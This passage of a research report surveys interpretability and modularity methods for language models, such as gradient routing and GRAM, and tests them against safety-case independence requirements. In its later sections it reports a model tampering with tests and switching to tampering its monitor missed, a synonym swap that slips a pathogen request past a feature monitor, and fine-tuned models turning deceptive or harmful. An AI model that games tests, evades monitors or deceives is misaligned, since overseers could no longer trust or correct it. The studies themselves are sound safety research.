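Researchers who choose the categories in advance may miss divisions that the model uses. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find the categories. The algorithm starts with a grid showing how active each neuron is on each sample of text, and sorts the neurons and samples into matching groups. It moves one neuron or sample at a time to whichever group most improves a score, until no move raises the score. The score is higher when neurons are more active on the samples in their own group, and when the groups are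 similar in size.

They tried this on Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. With ten groups, one seemed to be about algorithmic programming and another about writing. With 20, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. A classifier given only the average activity of each group identified a text's category about 82% of the time, compared with about 80% for the best ordinary clustering method.

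The heat map of the groups shows their activity, which the algorithm was designed to maximise. Its bright diagonal makes it look much like a damage matrix, but the experiments did not switch any groups off. They measured how active the groups were and how well they predicted categories, so the results are evidence of decodable structure. Every neuron belongs to exactly one group because the algorithm requires it. The 82% is the classifier's accuracy, not the share of the model's behaviour that the groups explain.

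### Tracing one answer at a time

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the steps behind one particular answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a team at Anthropic trained a substitute for a model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has up to 30 million features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and only a small number are active at once. The team then graphed how the active features influence one another and the next token.

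For example, one prompt contained the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leading to features for their first letters, which promote "DAG".

The largest model they applied this to was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but they measured the substitute's quality on a smaller, 18-layer model. When the substitute replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test left out easy predictions, and including them would have raised the figure.

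To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes", which correct the substitute model's errors. The corrected version reproduces the original model's output exactly, but part of the calculation remains unexplained. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing the error nodes from feature circuits severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable part depends on the unexplained part.

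Newer transcoders explain more of a model's computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. In the best one, 62% of the prompt's influence on the predicted token passed only through explained nodes. This figure leaves out an important step, because the method takes as given which earlier tokens each attention head attends to and does not explain why.

When Ameisen and colleagues changed features to check their graphs, later features and the output mostly responded as predicted. This is good evidence about how the model reached one answer. But a graph for one prompt does not show which other abilities use the same features, so it cannot show that removing them would be safe.

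### Dividing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) expressed each of a model's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. They trained the pieces so that as few as possible are necessary for any one token and the unnecessary ones can be switched off in any combination.

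The phrase "in any combination" matters because two pieces may cancel each other out. Switching off both would then leave the output unchanged, even though switching off either one alone would change it.

Their model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. With the other pieces wholly or partly switched off, prediction error rose from 2.71 nats to between 2.84 and 3.02. The original model had reached that level of error after only 8% to 27% of its training.

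Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces. The output changed moderately after a 20-step search and almost 50 times as much after 320 steps. They acknowledge that the method is less robust than they would like, but argue that complete robustness may not be necessary because such combinations would rarely come up in practice.

They also edited a piece that helps complete emoticons so that the model would finish them with the letter "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects, even though the researchers had picked a behaviour that seemed to involve only a few pieces.

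A later method works on larger models but has mostly been applied to one matrix at a time. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece to a feature in the model's activations. They decomposed just one matrix of the largest model they tried, Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The only model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, from 2019.

To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 57% of the time with their method and 22% with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

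Cao and colleagues then removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. But the chosen feature still changed only about 5% as much as the other features did, apparently taken together. The test did not measure how the removals affected the model's abilities.

### Training with most weights at zero

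The clearest small circuits come from models trained in an unusual way, with most of their weights forced to be zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained this way on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each one. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The model could still do a task when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activity, but it did much worse when only the circuit was disabled.

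The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that record to the end of the text. A circuit for nested lists measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

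*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that researchers can interpret single weights in weight-sparse transformers without first decomposing the weights, whereas in ordinary models individual weights may have no recognisable function.

Disabling a circuit shows that its task depends on it, but the same neurons may also serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues found that only some neurons in their circuits kept a single meaning across all the training data. The circuits for more complex tasks were also less tidy. The one for nested lists had 283 connections to the rest of the network, even before counting some less important neurons.

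This kind of model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match frontier ones. They suggest instead training a sparse model to imitate an existing model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and think this could be useful in safety cases. So far they have linked sparse models in this way only to an ordinary four-layer model, and have tested the link on two simple coding tasks.

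## Can training build parts that can be removed?

With gradient routing, developers who train a model from scratch can choose in advance which weights will hold its knowledge of virology, rather than search for them afterwards. They let virology texts change only those weights. Deleting those weights should then remove that knowledge and leave the rest. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

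In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change to that weight would affect the prediction error. The algorithm then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, a text *x* changes a weight *w* like this:

change in *w* = −(step size) × *m*(*w*, *x*) × (gradient for *w*)

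For a virology text, the mask *m* is 1 for the weights set aside for virology and 0 for all others, so only those set-aside weights learn from the text. The other weights still help make the prediction.

Developers could instead leave virology out of the training data, which researchers call data filtering. But vaccine researchers would need a second model, and any virology text the filter missed would train the whole network. Gradient routing seems to cope better with missed texts. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a small model's residual stream. After training, the same number also promoted "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed, an effect they call absorption. Once a part is useful for a topic, it helps predict other texts on that topic, which leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from.

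Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 nats on texts about hazardous biology and even more, by 1.94 nats, on ordinary web text. Brief fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the damage to general performance. After further training on two of the biology texts, the model's error was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.18 nats on biology and 0.03 nats on web text. The deleted neurons held some knowledge of virology that the rest of the model lacked, but the rest of the model also depended on them.

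### Why removing a part can damage the rest

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found the same kind of dependence when they tried to isolate memorised text. They trained a model on 20,000 short stories and another 100 repeated 128 times so that the model would memorise them. They let the repeated stories update only "memorisation" neurons in the MLPs, and the other stories update only the general neurons.

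Even with all its neurons in place, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinarily trained model, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse, and this effect grew as training went on.

The masks controlled which neurons learned from each story, but every neuron still contributed to every prediction. So when the model trained on ordinary stories, the general neurons learned to work alongside the memorisation neurons, an effect Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. They prove that, in a simplified network, deleting the memorisation neuron does not produce the same network as training without the memorised example.

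This is a hard test for gradient routing, because the repeated stories were the same kind of text as all the others. The finding probably applies to subjects as well, because the 2024 virology experiment had a similar problem even though virology has more vocabulary of its own.

Ghosal and colleagues' own design trains most neurons on all the data. In their small experiments, 70% of the MLP neurons were shared in this way, and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each story had a fixed selection of sinks, which were on whenever that story appeared, while the rest were off. The shared neurons couldn't rely on any particular sink, because it was usually off. They also tended to forget the details of one story while learning from others, but that story's sinks kept the details because they were subject to less interference.

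The design worked in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in prediction error between memorised and new stories, and the model predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model. Up to half of the gap may have remained, so much of the memorisation could still be in the shared neurons. The developer also has to recognise copies of the same text, although the method still worked when about 10% of the labels were wrong.

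### Practising without the removable part

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addresses the dependence more directly. The removable part consists of a few neurons and attention heads in every layer, and training follows three rules:

| Text | What makes the prediction | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | The whole model | The removable part only |
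| Labelled as another subject | Everything except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | The whole model |

The middle rule trains the model without the part that will later be removed. Developers need not apply it to all ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues applied it to 25% of the ordinary text in one experiment and 10% in another, and treated the rest as unlabelled.

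They first trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and then removed its knowledge of Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When they hid 20% of the labels, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

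Spanish is easy to remove, since languages tend to separate even in ordinary training, but biology is harder. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general knowledge, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This is probably because many articles outside the biology category contain some biology, which a filter leaves in but absorption partly captures. The method was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training computation.

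Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology to see how quickly they would relearn it. The model with its biology part removed took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. It took only 50 steps for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to the target texts.

All these results measure prediction error. The models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as with data filtering.

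### A core with several removable parts

A developer may want to grant virology to one customer and cybersecurity to another. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a model for this purpose with a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Beside the usual MLP in each layer, which they call the core MLP, they placed a small auxiliary MLP for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever ones are on:

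*h*<sub>out</sub> = *E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + … + *m*<sub>N</sub>*E*<sub>N</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

*E*<sub>1</sub> is the core MLP, which is always on. The others are auxiliary MLPs, each with a switch *m* that is either 1 or 0. To serve a customer without access to virology, the developer sets the virology switch to 0 in every layer. The auxiliary MLPs for one subject make up that subject's removable part. Everything else, including the attention heads, belongs to the core.

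When the model trains on a virology text, the core and the virology part are both active. The virology part always learns from the text, and the core learns from the text with a probability that Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. Raising the spread makes the model more capable but its parts less separate.

A second setting controls how often a randomly chosen auxiliary part is also on while the model trains on ordinary text. If no part is ever on, the core works well alone but less well when the developer turns a part on. If one is always on, the core comes to depend on the parts and gets worse when they are all off, much as Ghosal and colleagues' general neurons did. Roland and colleagues recommend turning a part on for 20% to 50% of ordinary batches.

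They measure ability by a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its error on each subject as training proceeds, and fit a curve *L*(*s*) for the error after *s* steps. Reading this curve backwards gives the number of steps that the ordinary model needed to reach a given error:

compute ratio = *L*<sup>−1</sup>(error of the tested model) / *L*<sup>−1</sup>(final error of the ordinary model)

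A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the tested model predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for the subjects a customer may use and 0 for the rest. In practice it can't reach 0, because a model learns grammar and some science from general text, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

The clearest numbers come from a model with 26 million parameters, which Roland and colleagues trained on children's stories with four removable topics, such as alien encounters:

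| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering, one model per combination | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows the results after each model was fine-tuned on a small sample of the removed topics. The unlearned model recovered almost completely, while GRAM recovered about as much as the models never trained on those topics.

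The auxiliary spread was 0.3 in this test. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for permitted topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also increased the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so a developer can't get both the highest ratio for permitted topics and the lowest for removed topics by adjusting this setting.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. Because the general data included other scientific papers, the virology part could not look useful merely because it had learned how papers are laid out.

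GRAM roughly matched data filtering on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five. The model was as good at virology with all four parts turned on as with only the virology part on, so one training run could supply all 16 combinations of subjects.

Roland and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning test with about half a million tokens from each removed subject, and trained the model on them up to 200 times. GRAM again resisted the fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did. The test represents an attacker with limited resources. Roland and colleagues expect that more data or computation would partly restore the knowledge, even in a model trained on filtered data.

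A simpler method did about as well on most of these measures. It trains a model on general data only, then freezes it and trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each restricted subject. The adapters did worse than GRAM's parts when several were on at once.

GRAM had a larger advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters and hid the labels of half the training data. Data filtering and the adapter method had to treat the unlabelled texts as general data, so the whole model learned from them. GRAM turned on all its parts for these texts and trained them all. With all four subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other methods. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, slightly lower than the 0.99 for filtering.

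Absorption probably explains the difference. Shilov and colleagues had already measured it in their Spanish experiment, where Spanish texts mostly changed the Spanish part even without a mask. But the half-labelled GRAM result needed a different design, with a slightly smaller core and auxiliary parts about an eighth of the usual width. Real labels may also be missing in a less convenient pattern, because a classifier is likely to miss the texts that look least like virology, and absorption may capture those texts least.

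### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. In each, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and for both methods the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Their explanation is that a small model spends most of its training learning general language, which helps with every subject. A large model also learns details that appear only in the specialist texts, so it loses more when those texts are missing.

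Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better. Part of this improvement comes from the test's design, because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the original training data grew about a hundredfold.

The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained only one GRAM model at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion. The larger one was unexpectedly good at virology. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients during training. They had adjusted another setting to compensate for the old method and did not change it back.

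The GRAM researchers do not know whether the trend continues to frontier scale, and adding GRAM to a company's training system would take considerable work. They measured prediction error, which usually tracks practical ability but may not capture all of it. They also did not test whether the separation survives post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. If a dangerous ability relies on the same knowledge as a useful one, there may be no way to separate the two cleanly.

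Gradient routing can be used during post-training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by tampering with the test, and their monitor recognised only one kind of tampering. When they penalised the tampering the monitor caught, the model switched to another kind on about 26% of attempts. When they instead let the flagged attempts update only a removable part of the model, and then deleted that part, tampering of every kind fell almost to zero. The model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before. The experiment isolated a behaviour as the model learned it, so it does not show whether GRAM's virology part would stay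 separate during post-training.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Developers can apply GRAM only to a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method meant to create a removable part in an existing model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

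REX adds eight experts to every layer. They start as copies of the experts that hazardous texts use much more than ordinary texts do, and REX weakens the originals. Training then continues on both kinds of text, but hazardous texts update only the new experts, and ordinary texts update only the old ones, with the new ones switched off, as in selective gradient masking. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous material to the new experts.

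Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts and use RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains. They keep the deleted experts, so they can reattach them for authorised users or for further training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing would score 25%:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
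|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU on the original, without REX | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts reattached after RMU | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Fine-tuned with new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned after deletion | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Best of nine unlearning methods, after the same fine-tuning | 76.0 | 75.6 | 60.8 |

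Reattaching the new experts to the Qwen model restored almost all of its hazardous knowledge, so they clearly contained it. But deleting them without RMU left the model's score at 62.9%, which means much of that knowledge was also elsewhere in the model. This result falls short of GRAM's goal, and the low scores in the third row depend partly on RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tuning can undo.

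The last three rows test this with ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material. REX did best when the new experts were attached during fine-tuning and removed afterwards, because they absorbed much of what would otherwise have revived the knowledge elsewhere in the model. Only the developer can do this. Anyone who downloads the public version has to fine-tune it without those experts. The next row is closer to that case, and its scores rose to between 56% and 65%. Those scores are still better than the unlearning methods' scores, but much higher than before fine-tuning.

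REX also removed some ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous kind. After deletion and RMU, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, were 4 to 6 points below the original model's. Biology and health made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss. On those subjects, the Intern-S2 model scored 68.2% after both steps, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone.

It worked better for cybersecurity. Fine-tuning the three models with the new experts attached, then deleting those experts, lowered their scores on the corresponding test from between 51% and 59% to between 27% and 34%.

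### Experts trained on separate data

Another way to build a removable part is to train only that part on a particular dataset. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) did this in *FlexOlmo*, a project for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private data. The project then combines the experts into a single model.

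Training each expert alongside the frozen model prepares the experts to work together, even though they are not combined until the end. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the combined model averaged 38.8 on their tests, compared with 46.7 for the standard version. Its mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

If an organisation withdraws, the project deletes its expert. No other expert has learned from that organisation's data, so deletion gives a much stronger guarantee than gradient routing can. But the guarantee covers only the data, and the model may have learned the same ability from other data. The public model, which had trained on no articles classified as news, scored 76.0 at writing news, and the combined model with a news expert scored 80.7. In mathematics, the scores were 8.2 and 48.5. Deleting the relevant expert would therefore remove most of the model's mathematical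 ability but little of its ability to write news.

FlexOlmo's experts can specialise because they share a capable public model. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own expert and has no large shared core. On the children's stories, DEMix's compute ratio was only 0.25 on general text and 0.18 on permitted topics. Each expert had to learn basic English from its own small share of the data.

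## Would a decomposable model meet the independence and interface requirements?

GRAM can give a model a removable virology part, but Armstrong and colleagues found no separable part for any academic subject in ordinary models. The evidence needed for a removable part depends on whether the developer wants to use it in a safety case to share a requirement between elements, to run elements of unequal quality side by side, or to keep old arguments after a change.

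Six requirements cover these uses. Three come from ISO 26262 and concern redundancy, cascading failures and common causes. Rushby argued for two more, on behaviour after failure and outside enforcement. Kelly's change scenarios test the sixth, that changes stay local. The evidence in the table comes from published work, but the verdicts are this report's inferences.

| Requirement | Best available evidence | Gap | Verdict |
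|---|---|---|---|
| Each redundant part meets the safety requirement alone | None, because removable parts hold different subjects | No part guards against another's failure | Not met |
| No cascading failure | GRAM's core predicts general text well with its parts removed | Researchers measured prediction error, and only with parts that worked | Partly met if the part is absent |
| No common cause | None that measures how often parts fail together | Parts share a training run, labels, attention heads and later training | Not met |
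| The interface covers failed behaviour | Proofs about toy models and single layers | No useful guarantee for a whole language model | Not met |
| Something outside the part enforces the separation | Masks during training and a switch during use | Nothing limits what an active part sends to the rest | Met for an absent part only |
| Changes stay local | Developers can add a part beside a frozen core | Narrow fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour | Met only while the core stays frozen |

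### A removable part is not a backup

Unlike the parking brake's computer and its monitoring chip, a model's core and its virology part do not share a safety function. If the safety requirement is that the model must not help anyone make a dangerous virus, the virology part is a source of the hazard, and the core does nothing to prevent it.

Being able to remove a part cleanly therefore cannot by itself justify ASIL decomposition. This follows from the definition of ASIL decomposition, so no experiment on the part could change it. Even if a perfect damage matrix showed that two parts were separate, each would still have to meet its own safety requirement in full.

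A developer could add redundancy by serving a customer the model without its virology part and also running a separate program that blocks virology questions. Anyone seeking forbidden help would then have to get past the program and also make up for the missing knowledge. The two measures could share the requirement only if they met both conditions for decomposition.

One likely shared cause of failure is the definition of virology. If the same classifier labelled the training texts and now screens the questions, then texts on any topic it fails to recognise will have trained the core, and questions on that topic will pass the screen. A second classifier might miss the same topics if its developers worked from the same list. The developer could check for this by asking experts to write questions on dangerous topics, then counting how often the screen misses a question that the core can answer.

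### What an active part can do to the rest

A removable part is more likely to meet ISO 26262's coexistence rule, which requires only that a less trusted element cannot interfere with a more trusted one. Once removed, the part cannot interfere with the core. The core might still have come to depend on the part, but GRAM reduces this risk by training the core both with and without the parts.

It is harder to show that active parts are independent. In a car's control unit, software parts can interfere with each other through memory and processor time, among other routes. A transformer blocks these two routes, because no part can rewrite another part's weights while the model runs, and each of GRAM's MLPs does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. But everything an active part produces goes into the residual stream, which every later layer reads.

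Roland and colleagues ran one relevant experiment, in which they gradually raised a single part's output from zero to its normal strength. Performance on the part's subject recovered, and performance on general text did not change. This is good evidence about weakened parts, but they tested only parts that had trained normally. A part that has learned from poisoned papers might send the core something quite different.

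Rushby proposes that engineers write down an "external fault hypothesis", which lists the ways a component's neighbours may fail. For GRAM's core, the cautious hypothesis is that the virology part may add any numbers to the stream. Nobody could show with current methods that the core behaves safely under that assumption. A designer might cap the size of what a part can add, much as a bus guardian limits when a computer can transmit. But small patterns in the stream can carry meaning, so a cap on size would not limit what the part can communicate.

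Ordinary models have no obvious place for a boundary. Armstrong and colleagues found that neurons favouring one language were scattered among the others. They found language-selective neurons in every group of 128 neighbouring neurons, in all three of their models. GRAM at least gives each part its own MLP, so a developer can leave that part's weights out of a copy of the model.

### Proofs about what a part will do

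The strongest guarantee a developer could give about a part is a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write such proofs using knowledge of how a model works. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

Anyone can prove how accurate one of these models is by running it on all 17 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted proofs that needed far less calculation. They had worked out that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, so they could check those two steps instead of every input. Three of their 102 proof strategies show the trade-off:

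| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each one exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation and check less | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The shorter proofs guarantee less, and some of the shortest guarantee practically nothing, because the explanation leaves out some of the model's activity. That activity looks like noise, and since nobody knows how the noise from different components combines, a proof has to allow for the worst combination.

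This problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a substitute model that describes the activity in many layers with one shared set of features. The proof limits the substitute's error one layer at a time:

error after layer ℓ ≤ *K*<sub>ℓ</sub> × (error after layer ℓ − 1) + new error in layer ℓ

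Here *K*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the largest factor by which layer ℓ can magnify a difference in its input. If each of 30 layers could double an error, the limit would grow about a billionfold, even if the real error stayed small. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful limits inside single MLP layers but no useful limit for the whole model.

New error arises partly because several features affect the same neuron at once. Anyone who argues about one part at a time has to show that these interactions are small. Training can reduce them. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

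Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a method closer to Rushby's assume-guarantee reasoning. They treat each attention layer and the MLP after it as a block. For each block, they choose a range of inputs and use a verification program to calculate every output those inputs could produce. If each block's outputs fall within the range assumed for the next, the guarantees combine into one for the whole model.

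The guarantees for individual blocks cannot yet be chained together, because at layer 6 of GPT-2 the range that Ladner and Althoff can verify is about five times too small. A safety case would also need guarantees for whatever customers type, but a chained guarantee would show only that an interpretable substitute computes nearly the same thing as the model, and only for rewordings of one sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise certifies statements about attention only for a limited neighbourhood around one input.

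Ladner and Althoff also found a problem with monitoring the boundary by reading features. In their example, a request about culturing a pathogen activates features related to pathogens. After someone swaps in a synonym, the strongest features relate to workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would let the request through. Retraining the substitute reduced its verified error by about 90%, but they could still prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording. They attributed this partly to the model, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

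### A model served without its virology part

Suppose a developer serves a GRAM model to a software company and leaves out the virology part. The developer writes a safety case module called Virology Removal. Kelly's seven interface items might then look like this:

| Interface item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims that the module supports | The served model predicts virology texts no better than a model of the same size trained without them, even after fine-tuning on half a million tokens of virology |
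| 2. Evidence that it presents | Compute ratios on virology before and after that fine-tuning, beside those of the filtered model |
| 3. Context that it defines | One version of the model, prediction error as the measure, and an attacker with limited data |
| 4. Claims that still need support from some other module | A model that predicts virology this poorly gives no meaningful help towards a biological weapon |
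| 5. Claims that it borrows from a named module | From Serving Software: the virology part is off in every layer for this customer. From Later Training: nothing after the main training run taught the core virology |
| 6. Evidence that it borrows from a named module | From Data Labelling: an expert check of how many virology texts the classifier missed |
| 7. Context that it borrows from a named module | From Threat Model: the list of topics that count as dangerous virology |

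The module and its neighbours are imaginary, but Roland and colleagues' results would roughly support the first claim for their 800-million-parameter model. The wording follows Kelly's advice that claims at a module's boundary should state what the author would accept rather than what they would like. The claim "The model knows no virology" would be simpler, but no model trained on general text could meet it.

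Most of the safety argument depends on item 4, and removing the part provides no evidence for that item. The developer would need either tests with biologists, including some who paste the missing papers into a prompt, or an argument that a filtered model of this size is harmless.

The first claim rests on four assumptions, none of which is fully secure.

GRAM tolerates labels that are missing at random, but the texts a real classifier misses may include the most dangerous ones.

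**The core can have relevant knowledge.** In the 800-million-parameter experiment, Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.5, so the core, by design, also learned from about half of the virology batches. Removing the part still worked about as well as filtering, which is why the first claim is a comparison of the two models and not a claim that the core has no relevant knowledge.

**The switch is reliable.** The switch is ordinary software, so engineers can review, test and partition it with established methods. They would have to develop it as strictly as the hazard warrants, because one wrong entry in a customer's permissions would restore the missing knowledge. The developer could instead delete the part that holds this knowledge from that customer's copy. This would be safer but would require running several copies of the model, which GRAM was meant to avoid.

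**Later training must not leak virology into the core.** Every commercial model goes through post-training, which Roland and colleagues did not test, so there is no evidence yet for the borrowed claim in item 5.

### Fine-tuning the core

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the core on the software company's code. Under Kelly's scheme, this would be a local change if it affected only the module about coding. The developer could then keep the modules on honesty, dangerous advice and virology.

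Emergent misalignment makes this hard to justify. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original model gave none, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

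The largest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. For each behaviour they calculated:

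shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people on 60% of items before fine-tuning and 76% afterwards, the shift would be 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4. The averages over the 13 datasets were:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Help with CBRN weapons | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 | −1.7 |
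| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

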